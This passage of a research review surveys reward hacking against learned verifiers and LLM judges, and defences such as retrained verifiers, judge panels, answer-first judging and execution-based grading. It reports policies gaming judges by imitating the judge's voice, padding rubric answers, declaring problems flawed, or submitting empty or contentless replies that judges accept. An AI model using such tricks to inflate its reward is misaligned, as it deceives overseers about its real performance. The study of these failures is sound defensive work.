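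The ceiling also explains why Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low, by switching off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a fixed format with a final answer and a short trace. When the same model could reason at length, it solved 84% of a related set of problems, where the ceiling was 0.164 and the gap after self-play was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

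The gap of 0.74 therefore comes from a model that Zhou had prevented from reasoning, on problems most of which it could otherwise have solved. High accuracy limits the gap but does not make the judge reliable. In the run with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, and the gap was small because the model gave few wrong answers.

Accuracy is also low without any such restriction when tasks are hard for the policy. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judge them without running them. Using a program that the judge accepted, instead of a single attempt, raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59 and the share of programs that passed the hidden tests from 27% to 29%.

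Self-play doesn't always inflate the score, even when the score has room to rise. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy barely changed in any of them. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

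In these experiments, the policies learned almost nothing from training on a learned verifier's scores. In a larger run, the policy followed a more typical course, first improving and then getting worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. It judged each solution eight times independently, and the reward was the fraction of times it accepted the solution.

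The judge solves about 66% of these problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises its training. The policy's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. Training with an answer key instead of the judge gave a peak of 77.3%. The judge's verdicts were good enough to improve the policy, but a developer without an answer key could not have told from the reward when to stop training.

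The policy also learned to write parts of its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Other solutions used an authoritative tone or declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. None of the tests with edited answers included imitation of the judge.

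When the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to game it sooner. The policy also took less time to game a judge that compared two solutions than one that scored a single solution. This appears to conflict with Raina and colleagues' finding that comparison is safer, but their attack used a phrase fixed in advance, while a policy in training can adapt to whatever makes one solution look better than another.

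### Rubrics with a weak and a strong verifier

For tasks without an answer key, developers often write a rubric for each question that lists weighted criteria. A learned verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. A policy can game this reward by exploiting the verifier's mistakes or what the rubric leaves out.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers on the same rubrics. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76%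 of scientific ones, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

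Most of the late gains with the weak verifier were therefore false in the panel's view. The share could have risen because false credits became more common or because genuine improvements became rarer. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their medical share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The strong verifier's remaining errors are harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did, so it may have been right to credit some of the answers that the panel rejected. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less well, so the difference between the weak and strong verifiers is better supported.

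An outside test supports that contrast, but the damage was moderate. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its improvement.

GPT-5.4 also described why the verifier had been wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. On a rubric for the median task, they might look like this:

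- The criterion asks for an explanation of odd and even lists, and the verifier credits an answer that explains only odd ones (36% of cases).
- The answer never states that the list must be sorted, and the verifier infers it from context (35%).
- The criterion asks for the average of the two middle numbers, and the verifier credits any mention of averages (29%).

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore use a fairly small sample from early in training to learn which kinds of error to expect.

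Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers while seeing the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In both runs with the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

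A better verifier doesn't fix a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

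The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. The policy could earn credit by adding claims, and its answers grew longer and contained more false ones. The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for the second comparison, which told the judges to score conciseness and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. HealthBench can't show which comparison is fairer, because about three-quarters of its weight also rewards including content. The study ran each configuration only once.

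### Auditing a verifier before training

All of these studies found the problem after training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked whether testing the verifier alone could predict it. They chose the task of explaining access-control decisions because they needed to be able to compute the true score of every answer.

The model reads a set of rules and a request, for example from an intern who is not logged in and wants to email personal data to a public website. It explains why the rules allow or block the request. A request has ten features with a few possible values each, which makes 124,416 possible requests, and a program can check them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

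The exact reward compares the features an explanation cites with the minimal sufficient sets. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set, and recall is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation cites. The reward is their harmonic mean, minus penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, three of which belonged to a minimal sufficient set. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its exact reward was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it 1.00.

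That sufficiency check was one of seven flawed verifiers in the study. Before using them, the researchers tested each one on a set of prepared explanations, some accurate and others incomplete, padded or wrong, and calculated two numbers. The selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the true average, so a positive value means the verifier's scores are too high on average.

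They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each verifier. The policy's true score before training was 0.731. Where the last column has two values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
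| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

When trained against the sufficiency and recall checks, the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the verifier gave a score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. The decision-only check soon gave every answer full marks, so GRPO-style training had no score differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading weakened the training signal. The last three verifiers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and they did little or no harm.

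The LLM judge was a useful test of the audit. Its scores were too high early in training, and the researchers informally expected the policy to game it. But the audit found few ranking errors and a slightly negative gap, which suggested little harm. In the single run, the policy ended level with those trained on the exact reward.

To predict the size of the damage, meaning the true score lost relative to training on the exact reward, the researchers fitted

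damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that changed the policy. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so they conclude that optimism does 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reaches the policy. The raw results of these first runs are less clear. The sufficiency check and the 15% misreading had similar selection errors and cost about the same, 0.20 to 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.22. They differ in the formula mainly because the sufficiency runs skipped more steps.

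The researchers did this fit after the first runs, so only their replications test it as a prediction. They repeated the training with different software, two models and several other changes. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten replication runs, and by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage, this time in the raw results too. With matching settings, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with the sufficiency check, and 0.018 and 0.012 with the 15% misreading.

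The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 for the sufficiency check, compared with about 0.22 originally. The formula predicted 0.311 for the first replication, but the result was 0.084. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. The audit is therefore better at identifying which verifiers are risky than at estimating how much damage they will cause.

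Like a list of edits, the audit can miss any trick that its examples leave out, such as writing in the judge's voice. It exposed the sufficiency check's weakness because the prepared explanations included padded ones and the researchers could compute each explanation's true score. On most tasks, people would have to label the examples instead.

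## Repairing the verifier without running anything

Developers who know which answers fool a verifier can repair it without running a program. They can retrain it on those answers, combine it with other verifiers, or make it solve the task before it considers the answer.

### Retraining on answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who collected the contentless replies in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also trained a verifier, Master-RM, to reject such replies. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, kept the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. For the median task, that sentence might be "To find the median, we need to look at the numbers in the list."

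The table gives the share of the ten contentless replies that each verifier accepted. The last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any single reply on any of the five question sets.

| Verifier | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained as a verifier | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

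Ordinary verifier training had already removed most of the weakness, and adding the truncated solutions to the training data removed most of what remained. The 7B model still judged ordinary answers about as well. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the same model trained without the truncated solutions.

The repair generalizes beyond its own examples. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added data, and four are a blank or a punctuation mark, which look nothing like an opening sentence. But all ten are answers with no content, and Zhao and colleagues did not test phrases that normally come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

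In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested Master-RM on a larger pool of short, natural-looking strings found by searching against other judges. They counted a problem as a failure if the verifier accepted any string from the pool in place of a solution. Master-RM failed on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the question set, compared with at most 0.02% with the original ten replies. It accepted none of the new strings when they followed a full but wrong solution. A search aimed at Master-RM itself might find more strings that it accepts.

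The two papers' rates are not directly comparable. One of the ten replies fooled General-Verifier on most AIME problems in Zhao and colleagues' test, but in Li and colleagues' test none of the ten fooled it on any AIME problem.

Li and colleagues also retrained judges on the strings they had found and measured how far the protection extended. For Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on a Llama model, retraining cut the failure rate on strings found with related models from 99.1% to zero. On strings found with other model families, the rate was 30.4% before retraining and 32.3% after it, so the judge had learned little beyond the examples.

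The researchers then sorted the same training strings into nine classes by how each seemed to work, and drew examples from every class. The failure rate fell to 10.0% on strings from other families and was 12.3% on 3,954 strings found afterwards. Retraining on only the ten contentless replies gave a failure rate of 15%, lower than sampling from the pool of 265 strings without regard to class. Variety therefore mattered more than quantity for this judge. Judges built on Qwen models generalised well without the sorting.

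Li and colleagues also used a retrained judge in reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues had not done with Master-RM. With the original Qwen3-30B judge, the policy collapsed into exploiting false positives in five of ten runs on competition mathematics and three of ten on school arithmetic. With the retrained judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the collapsed policies had learned to write nothing. They also report that a new, deliberate search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

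Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### A generator that corrupts correct steps

A fixed list of attacks becomes outdated as the verifier improves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead train an attacker alongside the verifier. The attacker is a generator that rewrites a correct step from a worked solution, and the verifier decides whether the new step is correct. For the median task, the generator might change "average the two middle numbers" to "take the lower of the two middle numbers".

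| Rewritten step | Verdict | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Reject | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accept | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Reject | −1 | −1 |

The generator earns a positive reward only by producing a wrong step that the verifier accepts. The two models, both based on Llama-3.1-8B, take turns training. Half of the verifier's training examples are correct steps, and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the verifier keeps catching old errors while it learns to catch new ones. Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium but do not claim that training reaches it.

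The generator's errors became subtler during training. On a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, it miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later, it calculated the probability for each case correctly but averaged the two without weighting them by how likely each case was.

Juneja and colleagues measured the benefit indirectly, by having the verifier guide other models as they solved problems step by step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier process reward model they tested, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But the individual scores in their results table average to a gain of 2.3 points across four solver models and five problem sets, and 3.1 points on JEEBench. On MATH500, the set closest to the training data, the new verifier never did better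 than ReST-MCTS. All the gains came from less familiar problems, where a verifier that had learned general signs of faulty reasoning should help most.

The new verifier also beat ReST-MCTS on university-level science problems, a subject outside the training data, but only by 1.2 to 1.7 points with each of the four solvers. With the smallest solver, a prompting method with no trained verifier scored 47.6%, higher than the new verifier's 43.2%.

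The verifier also missed a recurring error in which a solver applies a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, the solver used a convergence test for alternating series on a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the verifier had little chance to learn to detect such errors because the generator seldom produced them.

The labeling method limits which errors the verifier can learn from the generator. A program labels each rewritten step by comparing it with the original, using symbolic and numerical checks. For this comparison to work, the new step must be between half and twice the original's length and share most of its wording. A generator with these limits could hardly produce the opening sentence that received a perfect score from Qwen-7B in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The training covers a wider class of errors than its examples, but that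 class consists of small edits to correct steps.

Juneja and colleagues also used their verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting policy scored 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% for a policy trained with ReST-MCTS. Because the reward also included a check of the final answer, the result doesn't show whether a policy would game the verifier if the verifier were the only source of reward.

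### Panels of judges

If three judges made independent mistakes and each accepted half of all wrong answers, only one wrong answer in eight would pass all three. Zhou argues that judges without a reference answer can't make independent mistakes, because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. Zhou assumes that every qᵢ rises, or at least never falls, as s increases, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. The false positive rate of a panel that requires unanimity is then

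average over s of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃

The right-hand side is the rate for fully independent judges. The left-hand side is at least as large because the same answers tend to raise all three probabilities.

Suppose half of the wrong answers look implausible and each judge accepts them with probability 0.1, while the other half look plausible and are accepted with probability 0.9. Each judge's false positive rate is then 0.5. A panel that accepts an answer only when all three judges do has a false positive rate of (0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.365, about three times the 0.125 expected from independent judges. If training teaches the policy to write only plausible wrong answers, the panel's rate rises to 0.9³ = 0.729.

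Zhou extends the argument to majority voting and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns acceptance into rejection. All such rules are more likely to accept an answer as it becomes more plausible, and none can reject an answer that every judge is certain to accept.

In the most conservative run, a unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 55% of the wrong answers that Zhou's policy wrote after self-play, only two percentage points fewer than Llama alone. If the judges had erred independently at the same rates, the panel would have accepted 47%. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from the judges' individual error rates, and the overlap between their errors added the other eight points. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65%.

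Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

Panels are more useful when nobody has optimised the answers against them. On wrong programs from a policy that had not trained against any judge, the strictest of three judges accepted 25.7%, while a panel that required all three to accept let through 16.4%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted only about 7%.

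Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap in a different task. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

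where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many judges with the same average correlation join the panel, it can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while judges with independent errors would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one method that helped on some data and hurt on other data.

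A panel with few effective votes can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for checking e-commerce labels. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any single member. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but finding that judge required correct labels.

Zhou's inequality gives only a minimum for the panel's false positive rate, and it assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal. A judge that rejected plausible wrong answers for some other reason would break that assumption and could make the panel much stricter.

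### Making the judge answer first

Having a judge solve the problem itself is one way to give it such a reason, but simply asking it to do so did not work. Zhou told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem before scoring the submitted answer, and to reject the answer when uncertain. In a 128-problem test after self-play, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then made the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The judge could see the candidate throughout. The false positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, which is about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the test. A Llama-3.1-8B judge reached 0.035 with the same procedure. A reply with no content would also fail this check, because it contains no answer to match.

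Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished worked equally well. With the candidate hidden, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% after it, across all 1,319 test problems. It accepted 97% of correct answers.

The reason for the low rate is simple. Take a problem whose correct answer is c and a candidate whose answer w is wrong. The judge writes its own answer S and accepts only if S = w. Since w is not c, this can happen only when the judge's own answer is also wrong:

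P(accept) = P(S = w) ≤ P(S ≠ c)

Averaging over all the problems with wrong candidates gives

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy on those problems

The judge must reach its answer independently of the candidate. Otherwise a wrong candidate could mislead it and make its solving accuracy lower than in a test without candidates. Zhou uses this drop to detect judges that only appear to solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so solving independently would have kept its false positive rate below 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong candidates after being told to solve the problem must have been influenced by them.

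The actual false positive rate is usually well below the bound, because a false positive requires two solvers to reach the same wrong answer. A rate of 0.012 against a limit of 0.07 implies that this happened in about one in six of the judge's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effect in training that uses the policy's most common answer as the key. In one study, only 37% of those keys were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. On true-or-false questions, any two wrong answers are the same, so the false positive rate equals the bound.

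Zhou also used the judge's hidden-candidate verdict as the reward for self-play. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented gaming, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The reward also prevented inflation in three runs with a Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the solver. When the same Qwen model scored the gamed answers from two earlier Gemma runs directly, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, compared with about 1% or less when it solved the problems first.

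Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer, but extra room to reason may explain part of it. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that scored candidates could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

The bound gives the least protection on the problems a judge finds hardest. A judge that solves 93% of the problems the policy gets wrong can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers, but one that solves only 20% could accept up to 80%. These problems are probably harder than average for the judge too. Suppose a policy solves two-thirds of its problems, and the judge solves 95% of those but only half of the rest. The limit on the judge's false positive rate is then 0.5, not the 0.2 implied by its overall accuracy of 80%.

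Zhou's main experiment was unusually favourable in this respect. The policy and the judge were the same model, but Zhou restricted only the policy's reasoning, so the judge could solve far more of the problems than the policy could. Developers often face the opposite situation. In Kenton and colleagues' training run, for example, the policy soon overtook the judge.

A judge that is weak at solving problems also rejects correct answers. If a problem has only one correct answer and the judge never finds it, the judge rejects every correct candidate and accepts only those that repeat its mistake. Training on these verdicts would reward the policy for copying the judge's errors.

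Zhou found that the effect of committing to a solution first depended on the judge's ability when judges selected among 16 programs for each programming problem. It raised the score-truth gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong, but lowered the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B also ended at 0.23.

Even the stronger judges left a substantial gap on code. The bound depends on a script being able to tell whether two answers match, which is easy for whole numbers but not for programs. Two correct programs for computing a median may have almost no lines in common, and a faulty one may differ from a correct one by a single character. A judge that has written its own program can still be wrong about whether the candidate does the same thing.

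Unlike retraining or panels, answering first nevertheless gives the judge evidence that the candidate did not supply. A retrained verifier or a panel still bases its verdict on the policy's text, which the policy can learn to change until it passes. A judge that has itself computed the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 as 2.5 can compare that number with the candidate's 3, regardless of the comment above the code.

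## How a score is grounded in execution and why that makes gaming harder

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether two programs do the same thing, but a script can easily compare what they return. Running the programs also makes gaming harder because the score then depends on those results.

### Why the text stops mattering

An execution-free verifier's score can depend on anything in the answer's text, while a grader that runs the program uses less information. Let x be a submitted program and t₁, …, tₙ the test inputs. The grader records the program's outputs,

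O(x) = (x(t₁), …, x(tₙ))

and computes the score from those outputs alone:

score(x) = g(O(x))

Here g is a fixed rule, such as "1 if every output matches the expected one, otherwise 0". If two programs x and x′ return the same outputs on every test, then O(x) = O(x′), so they must get the same score. The table shows this for four median programs and two tests.

| Program | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Output for 4, 1, 3, 2 | Score |
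|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Faulty program with the comment "handles all cases" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The same faulty program without the comment | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Returns 2 for any three numbers and 2.5 for any four | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

The comment has no effect on the score. A policy can get the faulty program accepted only by changing what the program returns for 4, 1, 3, 2. The last program in the table passes without computing a median, so gaming is still possible, but it now requires a program that is correct on the tests and wrong on other inputs. If the policy can't see the tests and there are many of them, the surest way to match every output is to solve the task.

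In Chen and colleagues' terms for judges, such a grader is perfectly invariant to any edit that leaves the test outputs unchanged, and it needs no training for this. All six of Moon and colleagues' changes to code are edits of this kind, provided the grader doesn't also measure running time or memory. A reply with no content fails because there is no program to run. The grader's sensitivity isn't guaranteed, because it depends on which inputs the tests include.

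The difference matters most during training. In the earlier example, confident comments raised a verifier's false positive rate, but one suitable test with an even-length input would reject all those wrong programs, with or without the comment. A test suite's false positive rate can also rise during training, but only if the policy's wrong programs start to behave differently.

### Four conditions

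The argument depends on four conditions. First, the submission must not choose the tests. If the policy supplied them, it could submit the faulty median program with only odd-length lists. Seeing the tests in advance would help the policy nearly as much, because it could write a program that stores the answers. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, limits what an AI agent can learn about the tests. The agent submits changes to a code repository and gets back a score on a development set of tests, with a count of how many met each threshold. At the end, it chooses a final submission, which the grader runs on a separate set of tests that the agent has never had access to.

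The submission also must not be able to write to the channel that reports the result. The formula is valid only if the recorded outputs are the ones the program returned and nothing alters the score afterwards. In *FrontierCS 2*, the agent and the grader run in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The only link between them is a small program that forwards the agent's submissions and its calls to a language model. The submitted code still runs on the grader's side, so that side needs its own isolation.

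The observations must cover the behavior the developer wanted. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programs that language models wrote to simulate business processes. One program simulated loan applications and reproduced every recorded outcome in four sets of records. It ignored the recorded durations and always assumed that an applicant took one day to complete a form, which matched the records because every applicant in them had taken exactly one day. When the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the time it predicted was a full day too late.

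More tests don't help if they vary the wrong things. Programs written by two Claude models gave 6,352 answers to such what-if questions, and 277 were wrong. Requiring each program to reproduce the relevant records exactly left 207 wrong answers. Adding tests on randomly chosen kinds of input left 205. Most of the errors came from questions that changed the probability that a case takes a given route, and those probabilities never varied in the records.

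Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then built tests for the kind of change each question asked about. For example, if a question changed how long one applicant took, they changed a different applicant's duration and checked that only the later outputs changed. After these metamorphic tests, which resemble those researchers use on judges, only five wrong answers remained, but the full procedure also rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct ones. Nobody had trained the programs to pass these checks, so the result applies to ordinary mistakes, not to exploits a policy might learn.

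Finally, the submission's text must not influence any learned component that acts later. If a grader runs the tests and then gives the outputs and the program to an LLM judge for the final decision, the score again depends on the whole text, and a comment can change it.

The last two conditions can conflict. *JAMS* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent proposes programs, and each program must pass two checks before the system scores it on validation data. The first check runs the program on made-up requests. In the second, a language model from a different family reads the code, because tests can miss logic that only real inputs trigger. This reviewer can't see the program's scores or the agent's reasoning, but it does read text that the agent wrote, which could persuade it to approve a bad program. A program that fails the tests would still be rejected, but one with a flaw that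 only the reviewer would have caught could get through.

### Pass/fail tests

An ordinary set of pass/fail tests has no learned components, so it satisfies the condition about them. Whether the submission can influence the tests or the reported result depends on how carefully the developers isolate it, and coverage depends on the tests they write. The same approach works for some non-programming tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a script that inspected an application's final state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer-use tasks, while an LLM judge that read the agent's record and screenshots matched them on 95.

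Tests require someone to specify the correct behaviour in advance, and their pass/fail results provide little information for training. If all of a policy's attempts at a task pass, or all fail, GRPO has no score differences to learn from. The two designs below each address one of these drawbacks by reintroducing a learned verifier.

### A judge trained to write and run code

For tasks without ready-made tests, a judge can write its own. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called TIR-Judge that was trained to do this. It reasons in text, writes Python code, reads the output, and repeats these steps if necessary before giving its verdict.

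One example prompt asks for a letter written entirely in capitals, in which O appears at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a script that counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second also contained lower-case letters, so it correctly chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, counted by reading and found 23 and 20. It then chose the second response, reasoning that 20 was more than 23.

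The training data consisted of about 26,000 examples in which one response was known to be better than the others. They covered mathematics, code, instruction following, general conversation and safety. The reward for each judgement was

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × K)

where C is 1 if the judge preferred the right response and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the judge used the required format, its code ran without errors, and it ran code no more than three times. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 if all of this went well and 0.1 if it did not, while a wrong verdict earns nothing. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge had to avoid using code to earn the full reward.

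Xu and colleagues trained two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitated about 10,000 successful judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that could also run code. TIR-Judge-Zero was trained without a teacher model, alternating between reinforcement learning and imitating its own best judgements. The table gives average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of five sets of questions with checkable answers.

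| Judge (8 billion parameters) | Scoring one response at a time | Comparing two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with code, no further training | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 70.3% | 75.7% |

Without training, access to code barely changed the judge's average accuracy when it compared two responses, and lowered it when the judge scored them one at a time. Xu and colleagues describe the gains without training as below 1% or negative, which fits these averages but not all of their results. On the RM-Bench benchmark, for instance, access to code raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 66.9% to 72.1% when it scored responses one at a time.

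The extra data alone does not explain the improvement after training. When the researchers repeated the training on the same data with code execution switched off, the judge was less accurate on reasoning and instruction following, though slightly better on conversation and safety. Even with execution, TIR-Judge-Zero chose the wrong program in about three of every ten pairs on CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark of generated code, where execution might seem most useful.

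TIR-Judge only partly meets the four conditions. The tests don't come from the submission, but the judge reads the submission before deciding what to test, so a persuasive answer could steer it towards easy checks. The coverage of the checks also varies between judgements. The invariance argument does not apply because the judge can still see the submission's text when it gives its verdict.

The reward doesn't close this gap, because it doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the output. A judge that runs an irrelevant script, ignores the result and guesses correctly earns the full reward. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy against TIR-Judge, so its resistance to gaming is untested. When they used it for best-of-N selection, it beat a text-only judge by 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points on the harder problem sets.

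*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a stricter way to judge contest programs. The verifier can run its own tests, but to reject a program for a wrong answer it must also submit a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail. Anyone can then run the program on that input to check the rejection, so the verifier's false negatives are easy to expose. Acceptances require no such script, so there is no similar way to check for false positives, which a policy in training would exploit.

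### Counting a learned score only behind an outcome check

A process reward model can supply the finer detail that pass/fail tests lack, but a policy can game it. One solution is to count its score only when the program has passed. In *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the reward for an attempt is

R = F + T + T × P

where F is 1 if the attempt has the required format, T is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and P is the process reward model's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. A failing program with perfectly scored reasoning gets 1, and a passing program with the worst possible reasoning gets 2.

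Adding the three scores, as F + T + P, would give both programs 2. The larger problem is that when every attempt at a task fails, only P distinguishes well-formatted attempts from one another, so training reinforces whatever raises P. Multiplying P by T removes that incentive.

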